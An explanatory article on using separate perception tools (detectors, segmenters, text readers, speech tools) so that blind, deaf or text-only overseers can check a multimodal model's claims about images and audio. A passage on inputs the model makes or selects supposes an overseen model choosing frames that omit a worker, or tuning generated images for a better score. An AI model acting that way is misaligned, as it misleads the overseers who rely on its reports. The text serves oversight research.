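# Independent perception tools for overseers who cannot see images or hear audio

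## Supervising a model whose images or recordings the supervisor cannot perceive

Independent perception tools are separate programs, such as object detectors, text readers and speech recognisers, that turn an image or a recording into text, labels, coordinates or scores. They are useful for supervision when the overseer must judge an AI model's account of an image or recording that the overseer cannot see or hear. The overseer may be a blind or deaf person, or a language model that accepts only text. The model being judged, called the overseen model, is multimodal, which means it takes in images, audio or video as well as words.

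Suppose the overseen model describes a photograph of a warehouse floor as "two people, both wearing helmets; a forklift with nobody near it; a sign reading EXIT B". A blind safety officer, or a text-only model that screens such descriptions, must accept or reject the description. It consists of claims, which are single statements that someone could check, such as "there are two people". A hallucination is a claim that the photograph does not support. If a third person is standing beside the forklift, two of the claims are false, but the overseer cannot tell that from the wording.

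### Where the situation arises

Developers often choose a text-only overseer even when a model with vision is available. *VisionThink* (2025) trains a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, using a text-only language model to compare each answer with a reference answer and return 1 or 0. The paper explains that language models were chosen because they judged more accurately, hallucinated less and cost less to run than vision-language models. A check of 1,000 cases found no misjudgements. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for audio-language models, has GPT-4o grade answers against a reference text without the audio clip. Both grading tasks are fairly easy because the overseer is given the right answer. In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a language-model judge picks the better of two spoken replies by reading their transcripts, so it has no access to anything a transcript omits, such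 as tone of voice.

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, turned the overseer's lack of sight into a training signal. A vision-language model writes a caption for an image. A small text-only model, which never receives the image, then answers multiple-choice questions about it from the caption alone. The caption's reward is the share of questions the text-only model gets right:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_k = g_k]$$

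Here $c$ is the caption, $a_k$ is the text-only model's answer to the $k$-th sampled question, and $g_k$ is the stored answer. A caption scores well only if it tells a reader who cannot see the picture what they need to answer the questions. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) also uses a text-only judge, but to settle disagreements between two vision-language models. The judge's lack of access to the image stands in for a lack of expertise.

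Blind people face this situation in daily life. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. Among its blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI to describe images or read text aloud, and 51% of those users did so at least once a day. About 21% of them reported that a mistake by the AI had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Part of that gap may come from heavier use and higher stakes, since blind users more often rely on these tools for documents such as financial and medical ones. But people can only report the errors they discover. One participant caught serious mistakes in a tax form by checking with a human. Another asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That error was obvious because ointment is not chewed, but a plausible wrong dose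 would not have been.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people depend on automatic captions in much the same way. Of the 54 caption users in that group, 13 (24%) reported harm from a caption error, compared with 4% of nondisabled users, though the sample is small. One caption user in the survey got the wrong date for their naturalisation ceremony.

### Why a convincing description is weak evidence

An overseer who has only a model's description of an image has good reason not to trust it just because it sounds carefully observed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90 to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add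 to prompts. The invented details included car licence plates and expiry dates, and the text looked no different from text about real images. These models have since had successors, but a newer model is not necessarily safer in this respect. In some cases, the newest version of a model invented details more often than its predecessors.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish this effect, which they call a mirage, from ordinary hallucination, partly because a mirage can be correct. They trained a text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored both the frontier multimodal models and human radiologists, and its explanations were comparable to the reference ones. They do not claim that multimodal models never use their images, but an overseer cannot infer from a right answer, or from a well-reasoned one, that the model used the image that time.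 Audio has the same problem. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) reports that audio-language models keep around 60% of their full benchmark accuracy with no audio. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that mirage generation leaves a recoverable trace in a model's internal activations, so someone with access to those might do better than an overseer who reads only the output.

Detailed descriptions make the problem worse because judges reward detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked vision-language models to choose the better of two answers about an image and compared the choices with human preferences. Taking the image away from GPT-4o lowered its accuracy on one benchmark only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges mostly relied on informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds beyond a minimal reply. One question asked for the name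 of a park, which the picture did not show. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, over one that correctly declined to give a name. Asked directly, the same model recognised that the name could not be determined. For most of the judges, accuracy was over 50 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong one, and the bias grew when the judge had no image. Some of these judges are now old models, but a text-only overseer never has the image, so "a sign reading EXIT B" will look better to it than "a sign", even if the sign has no B on it.

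*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rate answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and human describers. The blind or low-vision raters found all three sources plausible, at 0.84 on a scale up to 1. Sighted raters who could see the image rated Gemini's answers well below the others for correctness. In interviews, the blind or low-vision raters said that extensive detail made answers seem more correct. They also trusted Gemini's short answers because those seldom expressed doubt. So they penalised hedging, even though it is often the honest response to a blurry photograph.

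More skill at judging does not fix this, because the information is absent from what the overseer reads. The cleanest measurement comes from text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave language-model judges a piece of writing either alone or with the source it was supposed to respect. On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more all scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In one example, a system answered carefully and politely that the passages it had retrieved did not allow it to estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The passages gave a price range, but a judge without them found nothing wrong all three times. A judge of text can be given the missing document, but an overseer who cannot see needs other text that contains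 information from the missing photograph.

### The model's own words, tool reports and ground truth

That text can come from very different sources, which are easy to confuse. The overseen model's description, any explanation of how it reached that description, and its replies to follow-up questions are all its own words. Asking it "are you sure there are only two people?" may usefully expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't add a second observer of the photograph.

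A tool report is the output of a separate perception tool that has processed the same image or recording as the model. It is evidence, but it can be wrong. A miss occurs when a tool fails to find something that is present. A false confirmation is a report that supports a false claim. A miss can cause a false confirmation. For example, if a warehouse holds three people and a detector misses one, its count of two supports the false claim that there are two people.

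Ground truth is the correct answer, which an experimenter knows and hides from the overseer to measure how well the overseer does. Overseers almost never have it outside experiments, and some of what is called ground truth is a tool report. CapRL calls its stored answers $g_k$ "ground truth", but a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote them. Xing and colleagues then filtered the questions with a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, keeping a question only if the smaller model gave the stored answer with the image and failed to give it without. This removes questions a model could answer without the image, and a wrong stored answer survives only if both models made the same mistake. The smaller model was also the starting point for the captioner under training, so the overseer is checking captions against answers that two models from the captioner's own family agreed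 on.

Hence the interest in independent tools. A perception tool is independent of the overseen model, in the plain sense, if it meets three conditions:

- It has its own weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. A second copy of the overseen model, or the same model under a different prompt, does not qualify.
- It gets the input directly, as the original file. If the overseen model passes on a crop or a touched-up version, the tool reports on whatever the model left in.
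- The overseen model neither runs it nor relays its output. When the overseen model writes "the detector also found two people", the overseer has received more of the model's own words.

Direct access also guards against a failure that Asadi and colleagues warn about, in which an upload fails and the model describes an image it never received. An ordinary object detector returns an error when it has no file to process.

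A second general-purpose multimodal model can meet all three conditions, and so can a narrow program that reads barcodes. Blind people already improvise something like this by running a photograph through several apps, as Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) note in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. The conditions concern how information reaches the overseer, so a tool can meet them and still fail on the same photographs as the overseen model. Ensuring that the two fail on different photographs is harder.

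### What tools can check in the warehouse photograph

The warehouse description holds at least five claims, and tools help with some of them much more than with others.

| Claim | What a tool could report | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| There are two people | A box around each person detected, with a score | Anyone the detector missed, or who stands behind a rack |
| Both wear helmets | Helmet boxes on the heads, or an answer to a question about each head | Whether a hard-looking cap passed for a helmet |
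| There is a forklift | A box with the label "forklift" | Little, if the vehicle is in plain view |
| Nobody is near the forklift | The gap in pixels between the forklift and each person | The distance in metres, what counts as "near", and anyone outside the frame |
| A sign reads EXIT B | The characters, with their position | Whether the last one is a B or an 8 |

"Nobody near it" is the hardest of these claims to verify, and probably the one a safety officer cares about most. The only evidence for it is that a tool found nothing, and a detector returns the same empty result whether it missed a person or the floor was empty. "Two people" also implies a claim of this kind, that there is no third person.

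The table does not cover some matters. Chen and colleagues sort errors in machine descriptions into content that the model fabricates, content that it misreads (such as "6mg" as "8mg") and content that it omits, such as a warning label on a medicine. Checking claims one by one can catch fabrication and misreading, but not omission. If there is oil on the warehouse floor and the description leaves it out, there is no claim to check, and the overseer would need to ask a tool for a general inventory of the image. A detector also cannot settle whether the floor is safe, which requires a standard of judgement, or whether the photograph was taken this morning, which requires facts that are not in the image.

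### Inputs the model describes, and inputs it makes or selects

So far, a fixed camera has taken the photograph, and the overseen model and the tools have each received the file. We call this a described input, meaning that the overseen model controls only its description of the picture. Neither the model nor the tools can alter the picture, so if the description and the tool reports conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

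The supervisor's position changes when the overseen model generates the image or recording, chooses it from many, or decides how to frame it. *CapRL++* (2026), a follow-up to CapRL, covers both arrangements. Its captioning half rewards a model for describing a picture it did not make. In its image-generation half, a model generates an image from a text prompt, a vision-language model answers questions about the prompt's content by looking at the image alone, and the share of correct answers becomes the image generator's reward. This tests whether the image matches the prompt, since there is no outside scene to compare it with, and the overseen model can adjust the image itself to get a better score. The same applies to speech when the overseen model produces the recording, as in the comparison of spoken replies from transcripts. Blind people who make things with generative tools are also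 in this position. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision makers of 3D models, notes that such users cannot independently confirm whether AI-generated visual content is accurate.

Selection is easier to overlook, because the image is genuine. If the overseen model steers a robot around the warehouse and decides when to take the photograph, it can send a frame that shows two helmeted people, a forklift and a sign but leaves out a third worker standing by the forklift. Independent tools working perfectly on the original file will confirm that everything the model says about the photograph is true, but the safety officer will still be wrong about the warehouse. Better detectors cannot find a worker who is outside the frame, so the officer needs a say in which pictures get taken, for instance through a second camera that the model does not control or frames drawn at random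 from the robot's full video.

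## Image tools: what detectors, segmenters, text readers and region queries report

Overseers check photographs mainly with four kinds of tool. An object detector draws boxes around things, and a segmenter marks the pixels that belong to them. A text reader (OCR, for optical character recognition) transcribes signs and labels. A region query sends a second vision model a question about one part of the picture. All four report their results as text that a screen reader can speak or a language model can process, but they fail in different ways, and the text rarely shows when they have failed.

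### How a detector turns a query into boxes

Older detectors are closed-set, meaning they find only the categories they were trained on. A common list is the 80 categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, which includes "person" but not "forklift" or "helmet". An open-vocabulary detector takes its query as text, so the overseer can ask for all three.

Many larger systems still use Grounding DINO, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Grounding DINO* (2023). It works in five steps:

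1. One network converts the image into more than 10,000 vectors, each describing a patch. Another converts the query, say "person, forklift, helmet", into at most 256 vectors, one for each word or piece of a word.
2. Attention layers let the two groups of vectors adjust each other, so that forklift-like patches stand out once the query contains that word. A mask stops unrelated names in the query from influencing one another.
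3. The detector computes the similarity of every patch with every word and keeps the 900 patches whose best match is strongest.
4. Six further layers refine each of those 900 candidates into a box.
5. The detector compares each box with each word once more, and that similarity, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, becomes the box's score for the word.

The third step, in symbols, is

$$\mathbf{I} = \mathrm{Top}_{900}\left(\max_{j}\,(X_I X_T^{\top})_{ij}\right)$$

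where the rows of $X_I$ are the patch vectors, the rows of $X_T$ are the word vectors, and entry $(i,j)$ of the product is the similarity between patch $i$ and word $j$. *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024), an open rebuild of the system, keeps the same final comparison: its account has every predicted box multiplied with every language token.

A cut-off then discards the low scores. For the warehouse photograph, at 1,280 by 720 pixels, the overseer might receive this:

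```
forklift   0.88   [640, 210, 1010, 560]
person     0.81   [212, 180, 318, 520]
person     0.77   [402, 195, 500, 505]
helmet     0.62   [238, 172, 290, 214]
helmet     0.58   [428, 188, 478, 228]
person     0.34   [985, 240, 1050, 470]
```

The four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box. The last line could describe the third worker, half hidden by the forklift, or a coat on a hook. With a cut-off of 0.5, the overseer never receives that line, and the remaining lines seem to confirm the false claim that there are two people.

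### How accurate the boxes are

To decide whether a box is right, evaluators measure its overlap with a box that a human drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. Benchmarks often count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, and stricter ones average the results over thresholds up to 0.95. The standard summary, average precision (AP), has a maximum of 100 and measures how well the detector ranks correct boxes above wrong ones.

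Detectors of this design have improved little on common objects. Liu and colleagues' small model reached 48.1 AP on COCO without training on COCO images, and *VL-DINO* (2026) reports 48.5 for a model with the same image backbone and much the same training data. The paper claims its clearest gains on rare objects. Its larger model reaches 41.8 on the rare categories of LVIS, a dataset with a far longer list of objects.

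A newer family of models writes box coordinates as text, one token at a time, the way a language model writes words. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these with Grounding DINO and with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The score has a maximum of 100 and falls with missed objects, spurious boxes and poorly fitting boxes.

| Model | Everyday photographs (COCO) | Many rare categories (LVIS) | Crowded scenes (Dense200) | Tiny objects from drones (VisDrone) |
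|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 60.6 | 52.6 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| Rex-Omni | 56.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 27.2 |
| LocateAnything (hybrid mode) | 59.1 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 63.7 | 56.6 | 75.6 | 40.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 37.1 |

Yu and colleagues built GroundAnything-VLM, so its first-place results deserve some caution. Their involvement is less likely to explain the differences between columns. Grounding DINO is competitive on everyday photographs but does badly on crowded scenes, and every model in the table does badly on tiny objects. By this standard, detecting three people on a warehouse floor is easy, but counting boxes on a distant rack is not.

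Some of the error is harmless to an overseer. Yu and colleagues also scored pointing, where a model only has to place a dot on each object. In crowded scenes, GPT-6 Astra scores 86.6 for points and 65.0 for boxes, which suggests that it finds many objects whose edges it places badly. Badly placed edges don't change a count. Grounding DINO scores only 32.9 even for points, so its main problem there is finding the objects at all.

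### What a score means, and what moves it

Open-vocabulary detectors' scores serve to rank candidates, and developers do not calibrate them uniformly as probabilities that an object is present (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*). A score of 0.81 therefore does not mean an 81% chance that the box holds a person. The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to calibrate scores, because AP depends only on the order of the boxes. Halving every score would leave AP unchanged but push every entry in the warehouse list below 0.5.

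Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, had this problem when they used a closed-set detector to check whether generated images matched their prompts. They kept the default cut-off of 0.3 to check whether an object was present, but had to raise it to 0.9 for counting because the detector put many extra low-confidence boxes on images with several objects of one kind. The right cut-off therefore depends on the question as well as the tool. A cut-off of 0.9 on the warehouse list would leave no people and no forklift. An overseer who receives a count without the cut-off and the detections that fell just below it is missing much of the evidence.

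Scores also depend on the wording of the query. "Person", "worker" and "a photo of a person" produce different text vectors, so the same image patch gets different scores. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested several detectors on street photographs with computer-generated objects painted into them. All of them depended strongly on the prompt, and results varied even between generic prompts with similar meanings. Location also mattered. Grounding DINO often found objects inserted at one spot on the road, but its misses clustered in other areas of the image. Using several wordings reduces the problem of prompt sensitivity but has no obvious effect on the misses related to location.

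Detectors also miss some types of object more than others. *DASH* (2025) manually checked the errors of a detector called OWLv2 and found that most came from a few object types. The detector overlooked pots and taps that were in plain view, and it did not count vans or trucks as cars. Not counting a van as a car is arguably correct, but if a description says "three cars" and the image shows two cars and a van, an overseer would see a conflict that is only about what "car" means. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) adds that text queries work poorly for separating things that look alike, such as certain dogs and muffins, and for finding objects that seldom appear in captioned training images, which may well include specialised warehouse equipment.

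A detector that misses objects can introduce errors when it is used to correct another model. Ren and colleagues used a detector to adjust a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about which objects were present. Accuracy rose on questions about absent but plausible objects, but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on questions with randomly chosen absent objects, probably because weak detector scores changed some correct "yes" answers to "no".

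### Asking for something that is not there

Safety officers often ask whether something is absent, and many detectors handle such questions badly. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) explains that models for locating a described object generally work on the assumption that it exists, and so have difficulty rejecting a description that fits nothing. When Liu and colleagues give Grounding DINO a full description, they take the highest-scoring candidate as the answer. Some candidate always scores highest, so a query for "the worker in the red jacket" returns a box even if nobody is wearing red.

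Detectors also differ in how often they report things that are absent. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that OmDet, another open-vocabulary detector, often made this error, and that cross-checking between detectors made it less common.

Meta's SAM 3 treats absence as a separate question. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, gave the model a "presence token", a component whose only job is to estimate whether the queried thing appears anywhere in the image. Each candidate region then has to answer an easier question, namely whether it is the thing, given that the thing is present. The final score is the product:

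$$s_i = p(\text{present}) \times p(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

If the first factor is close to zero, no region can score well, however forklift-like it looks.

Training data improved yes-or-no judgements about whether something is present more than the added presence token did. Carion and colleagues measured these judgements with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for guessing. Adding the token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. In a separate experiment, training on "hard negatives", phrases for things an image might plausibly contain but doesn't, raised it from 0.44 with none to 0.68 with 30 per image. A detector trained on few such phrases is likely to report that something is present when an overseer asks about a plausible but absent object.

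Ordinary benchmarks barely measure how well a detector recognizes that an object is absent. In Carion and colleagues' comparison on COCO boxes, a small Grounding DINO scores 45.7 AP and SAM 3 scores 56.4. They also built a benchmark with many phrases for objects that aren't in the image. Its score multiplies the accuracy of the located objects by a presence coefficient, which measures how well a system judges whether the named object is there. On this benchmark, Grounding DINO scores 3.4, SAM 3 scores 55.7 and human annotators score 74.0. Part of Grounding DINO's low score comes from the scoring rule, which ignores every prediction with a confidence below 0.5, even if a detector's confidence scores tend to run low. SAM 3 was also trained on data from the pipeline that produced the benchmark. Even so, its presence coefficient is 0.82, compared with 0.94 for humans.

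Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) ran the best test of absence detection in a realistic search, in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*. They took 100 to 1,000 frames from each of eight apartments and made 100 queries per apartment, 30% of them for objects that were not there. SAM 3 correctly rejected 67.6% of the absent objects when run on every frame, and 92.5% when run on only five frames picked by a search over stored captions.

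The detector was the same in both cases, but checking fewer frames gave it fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If frames were independent, an error in one frame out of 1,000 would be enough to bring correct rejections down to about 67% over 400 frames. A report that a forklift appears somewhere in a long video is therefore much weaker evidence than the same report about one photograph. However, checking fewer frames also reduced the share of present objects that the system found, from 72.5% to 63.8%.

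The same experiment shows a risk for overseers who rely only on text. A language model that decided from captions alone rejected fewer than 9% of absent objects. Paul and colleagues had allowed it to infer, and a caption that mentions a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner makes dish soap seem likely even when there is none. Adding SAM 3's scores to the captions raised rejections to 77.5%, still below the 92.5% that SAM 3 reached alone on the same frames, because the language model could overrule an empty detection. The combination found more of the objects that were present, 78.3% against 63.8% for SAM 3 alone.

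### Segmentation: masks, counts and areas

A segmenter takes an image and a phrase, click or box indicating a target, and marks the target's pixels. According to *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), when SAM 3 is given a phrase, it computes a number for every pixel, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and outputs a mask of the pixels that match the phrase, along with the image-level presence score.

*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and YOLO-World return only boxes, so people commonly get masks by passing those boxes to an earlier SAM model, which outlines whatever is inside. The detector's mistakes carry over to the mask. If the detector labelled a barrel "person", the overseer receives a precise outline of a barrel labelled "person", and the precision may make the error more convincing.

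A mask for the warehouse photograph is a grid of 921,600 yes-or-no values, too many for an overseer to read, so a small program has to reduce it to something like "two masks for 'person', covering 2.4% and 2.0% of the image; gap between the nearer one and the forklift, 150 pixels". The box around a forklift with raised forks includes empty air, and a person can stand inside that box without touching the machine. Masks distinguish that person from one who is touching the forklift, at least in the flat plane of the picture.

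Image tools don't give real sizes or distances. Mask area shrinks with the square of distance from the camera, so a worker standing twice as far away as another of the same height covers about a quarter as many pixels. A gap of 150 pixels could be one metre or six. To convert pixels to metres, the overseer needs the camera's position and lens, or an object of known size at the same depth.

Objects are counted by counting the masks above a cut-off, and the published accuracy is good. Carion and colleagues report the right count on 93.8% of images in one benchmark, CountBench, and on 86.2% in another, PixMo-Count. The average error was 0.12 and 0.21 objects respectively, so the wrong counts are mostly off by a little, but even an error of one matters for the warehouse claim. A count is too high when one object gets several boxes. It can also be too low, because Ghosh and colleagues found that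 overlapping objects of the same type could be merged into one box, which could happen with two workers standing shoulder to shoulder.

SAM 3 also accepts only short noun phrases, such as "yellow school bus" or "forklift", so it is unsuited to queries like "the worker standing closest to the forklift". In Paul and colleagues' apartment tests, SAM 3 run on every frame found 92% of the objects present when given short names like "microwave", but far fewer when given descriptions like "backpack by the couch". In the two faster versions, which let SAM 3 choose from preselected frames, the share found was 17 and 19 percentage points lower for descriptions than for short names.

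Some disagreements with a segmenter involve no error, because people themselves differ on whether a mirror includes its frame or what counts as "large". Carion and colleagues collected three expert annotations for each phrase in their main test set and scored each prediction against whichever annotation fitted it best. Even with this lenient scoring, human annotators reached only 72.8 for masks, and SAM 3 reached 54.1. The same ambiguity arises in the warehouse, where the tool may count a person pictured on a safety poster and the overseen model may not.

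### Text readers

In conventional OCR, a detector finds the areas that contain text, and a recogniser then converts each area into characters. The overseer receives strings with positions and, usually, scores, for example "EXIT 8, top right, 0.71". An end-to-end reader is a vision-language model that takes the whole image and writes out its text one token at a time.

The two designs tend to fail differently. A recogniser working on a small crop makes local mistakes, such as an 8 for a B or a 1 for an I, and the result often looks wrong. A vision-language model relies much more on common wording. Ren and colleagues describe a general mechanism in which a multimodal model's earlier words and familiar pairings increasingly influence the next word as it writes, so the output can stay fluent without support from the image. If glare hides the end of the sign, such a model may supply "EXIT B" because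 lettered exits are common. Modern recognisers also learn spelling patterns from their training data, so the difference is one of degree. Still, an overseer who cannot see the sign can tell that "EX1T 8" is probably a misreading, but has no such clue when the guess is fluent.

Published accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Yu and colleagues score text readers on position as well as wording, so their figures are lower than a count of correct characters would be. PaddleOCRv5, a conventional system whose results they took from earlier work, scores 58.6 on scanned receipts, 25.6 on ICDAR2015, which contains incidentally photographed signs and labels, and 25.7 on TotalText, which includes curved lettering. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scores 53.6, 48.9 and 53.6 on the same three. The conventional reader is therefore competitive on flat, printed pages but gets about half the general model's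 score on the other two datasets. A sign at the back of a warehouse photograph is much more like the text in ICDAR2015 than the text on a receipt.

Partial text is a worse hazard than garbled text because it can be legible. If a worker's shoulder covers the first word of a sign that reads "NO EXIT", an accurate text reader returns "EXIT" with a high score, which correctly reports the visible characters but not the full sign. Someone has to check the text's position for clues, since a string that ends at the edge of a person's box may continue behind them.

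*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya et al., 2026) describes a working system that gives a text-only model this kind of report to screen images for content unsuitable for children. An image classifier and an object detector run first, then an OCR engine extracts any text. A language model with 7 billion parameters receives the object labels and extracted words, but not the image. On 44 images where any danger lay mainly in the embedded text, the system caught all 25 unsafe ones. ShieldGemma-2, a vision-language safety model that processes the image directly, caught 84% of them.

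The text-only model also flagged 8 of the 19 safe images, so it could not always infer from the words how the image used them. On the full set of 1,054 images, where text mattered less, the text stage raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.4%. These results suggest that OCR helps a lot when an image's meaning depends on its text and little otherwise, but the company that sells the system ran the tests, and nobody has verified them independently.

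### Region queries

A detector can find helmets and people, but the helmet claim is about what is on each head. To check this with a region query, a program crops the image to each person's box, with some margin, and asks a vision-language model a question about the crop, such as "Is this person wearing a hard hat?" Other versions keep the whole image and mark the region with a point or an outline. The overseer receives a short answer, sometimes with the probability that the model assigned to "yes".

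Cropping helps because it enlarges the target and removes distractions. To check colours, Ghosh and colleagues cropped each object, painted everything outside its mask grey, and had an image classifier choose among phrases such as "a photo of a red car". Cropping and masking greatly improved the results. But cropping can also remove evidence. A box that is too tight can cut off a person's helmet, and a crop of only the forklift can't show whether someone is standing near it.

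A query can also pick out the wrong region. If the overseer writes "the worker on the left" instead of giving coordinates, a model has to work out which box that means. On RefCOCOg, a benchmark of such descriptions, Yu and colleagues report that Grounding DINO gets about 50 on their box score, GPT-6 Astra 75 to 79, and their own faster model about 91. The overseer can't tell from the answer alone whether it describes the right worker. Taking coordinates from a detector and printing them beside the answer is safer.

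A region query relies on a vision-language model, so it can make the same kinds of error it is used to catch. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) is the broadest recent audit of vision-language models as evaluators. It degraded outputs from two tasks, answering questions about images and generating images from text, for example by inserting an object that was not there or changing a spatial relation. Four prominent vision-language models then judged the resulting set of over 4,000 altered instances, of 40 kinds, by scoring single answers, comparing pairs, or using a reference answer.

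The evaluators often missed the damage, in some cases more than half the time. They did worst on fine-grained errors of composition and position, and they frequently missed invented content that contradicted the image. They did better when comparing two outputs than when scoring one, but they still missed some errors.

The evaluators in *Seeing Isn't Believing* graded whole outputs, so those figures are not error rates for region queries. A narrow question about a crop is an easier task, as Zou and colleagues' park example also suggests, since the judge did better when asked directly. SAM 3's development offers firmer evidence. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on human accept-or-reject decisions until it could check whether the masks covered every instance of a phrase. Substituting its score for SAM 3's own presence score raised the overall result from 54.0 to 61.2.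 A vision-language model can therefore judge presence better than a detector if it has been trained for that one question, but this result doesn't show that an off-the-shelf model will do as well on whatever the overseer types.

The wording of a question can mislead the tool. If an overseer asks "What colour is the third worker's helmet?" and there is no helmet, a model prone to describing images it never received is unlikely to report that the helmet is missing. The overseer can instead ask "Is there a helmet on this person's head?", which the tool can answer with a no.

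### What boxes, masks and short answers leave out

Many of the most important claims are about how objects relate to each other. Developers often work out these relations by applying simple geometry to the objects' bounding boxes. In Ghosh and colleagues' system, one object is "below" another if the centre of its box is lower by more than a minimum distance, which grows with the size of the boxes. Together with the system's other checks, this rule does reasonably well on simple scenes. Across 1,200 images, the system agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between two annotators.

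The rule fails for a suitcase under a table. Suppose both stand on the floor, and in the image the table is 200 pixels tall and the suitcase 160. The table's box runs from the tabletop to the feet, so its centre is 100 pixels above the floor, and the suitcase's centre is at 80. If the rule requires the centres to be at least a tenth of the combined height apart, which is 36 pixels, it finds no "below" relation, because they are only 20 pixels apart. Yet it would report a suitcase on open floor in front of the table as "below" the table, because nearer objects appear lower in a photograph. The word "under" depends on the space enclosed by the table, which neither box represents.

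Colour rules can fail on objects with holes. The mask is supposed to exclude the background, but Ghosh and colleagues found that their segmenter sometimes counted a hole as part of the object, and whatever was visible through it misled the colour classifier. A forklift is especially prone to this because its driver's cage is mostly open, so a yellow one in front of a grey wall could be reported as grey. Each step depends on the one before, and *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems which chain several specialised tools accumulate the errors of all of them.

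Newer models handle spatial relations much better than rules applied to a detector's boxes. RefSpatial, a robotics benchmark, tests whether a model can point to an object or free spot identified by its spatial relations. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Grounding DINO scores 14% on it and GPT-6 Astra scores 86%. On RoboSpatial, another such benchmark, Astra scores only 66%. The newer models are also general-purpose models or closely related to them, so an overseer who uses them for relations gives up some of the simplicity that makes a detector attractive.

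Actions are difficult to identify from a single frame, which can show a worker with both hands on a crate but not whether the worker is lifting it or putting it down. Tools that return object labels do not report actions, and a region query returns whichever action is more common for that pose. Video helps only if the tool compares frames.

Detectors handle negated queries poorly. "Person without a helmet" contains the word "helmet", so a detector that matches words to regions tends to return people who have one. *What "Not" to Detect* calls this an affirmative bias and notes that larger multimodal models did not beat dedicated detectors on the same task. It proposes special training data and a change to how the model combines words. With an ordinary detector, the overseer does better to search for people and helmets separately and subtract the number of helmets from the number of people.

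Physical plausibility matters mainly when the overseen model has generated the image. A detector will box a forklift whose forks pass through a solid pallet, because each part looks as it should. Marjit and colleagues show images with distorted or senseless content that existing automatic evaluators scored highly, and good images in unusual artistic styles that a detector-based check marked down. They were promoting a rival evaluator, but Ghosh and colleagues had already reported that their own detector made mistakes on clip art. A low score on a drawing may therefore reflect its style rather than its content.

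Intent is even harder to determine, because the image doesn't show it. Whether the third worker is waiting for the forklift to leave or is about to step in front of it depends on what happened before the photograph and on what the worker is thinking. A detector has no way to express an answer, but a region query can give one and usually will, even without that information.

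## Audio tools: transcripts, speaker labels and sound detectors

Suppose the overseen model has processed a customer-service call and reports that "the caller calmly agreed to the charge". The overseer is a deaf compliance officer, or a text-only model that screens such summaries. Separate tools can process the same recording and return something like this:

```
0.0-3.4   speaker 1   "there is a charge of forty dollars is that all right"
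3.4-5.6   no speech
5.1-5.5   sound event: door              score 0.44
5.6-6.3   speaker 2   "yes fine"         word confidence 0.93, 0.71
          speaker 2   mean pitch 205 Hz, loudness -27 LUFS
          speaker 2   emotion: neutral 0.48, angry 0.29, sad 0.14
```

A speech recogniser produced the words, with their start and end times in seconds. Its confidence figure is usually the probability it assigned to the word it chose and, like a detector's score, may be poorly calibrated. A diariser split the recording by voice and numbered the voices. A voice activity detector marked the stretches without speech. A sound-event detector labels noises, often from a fixed list, much as a closed-set object detector labels objects. Simple signal processing measures pitch and loudness (LUFS is a standard loudness unit), and a trained classifier produced the emotion scores.

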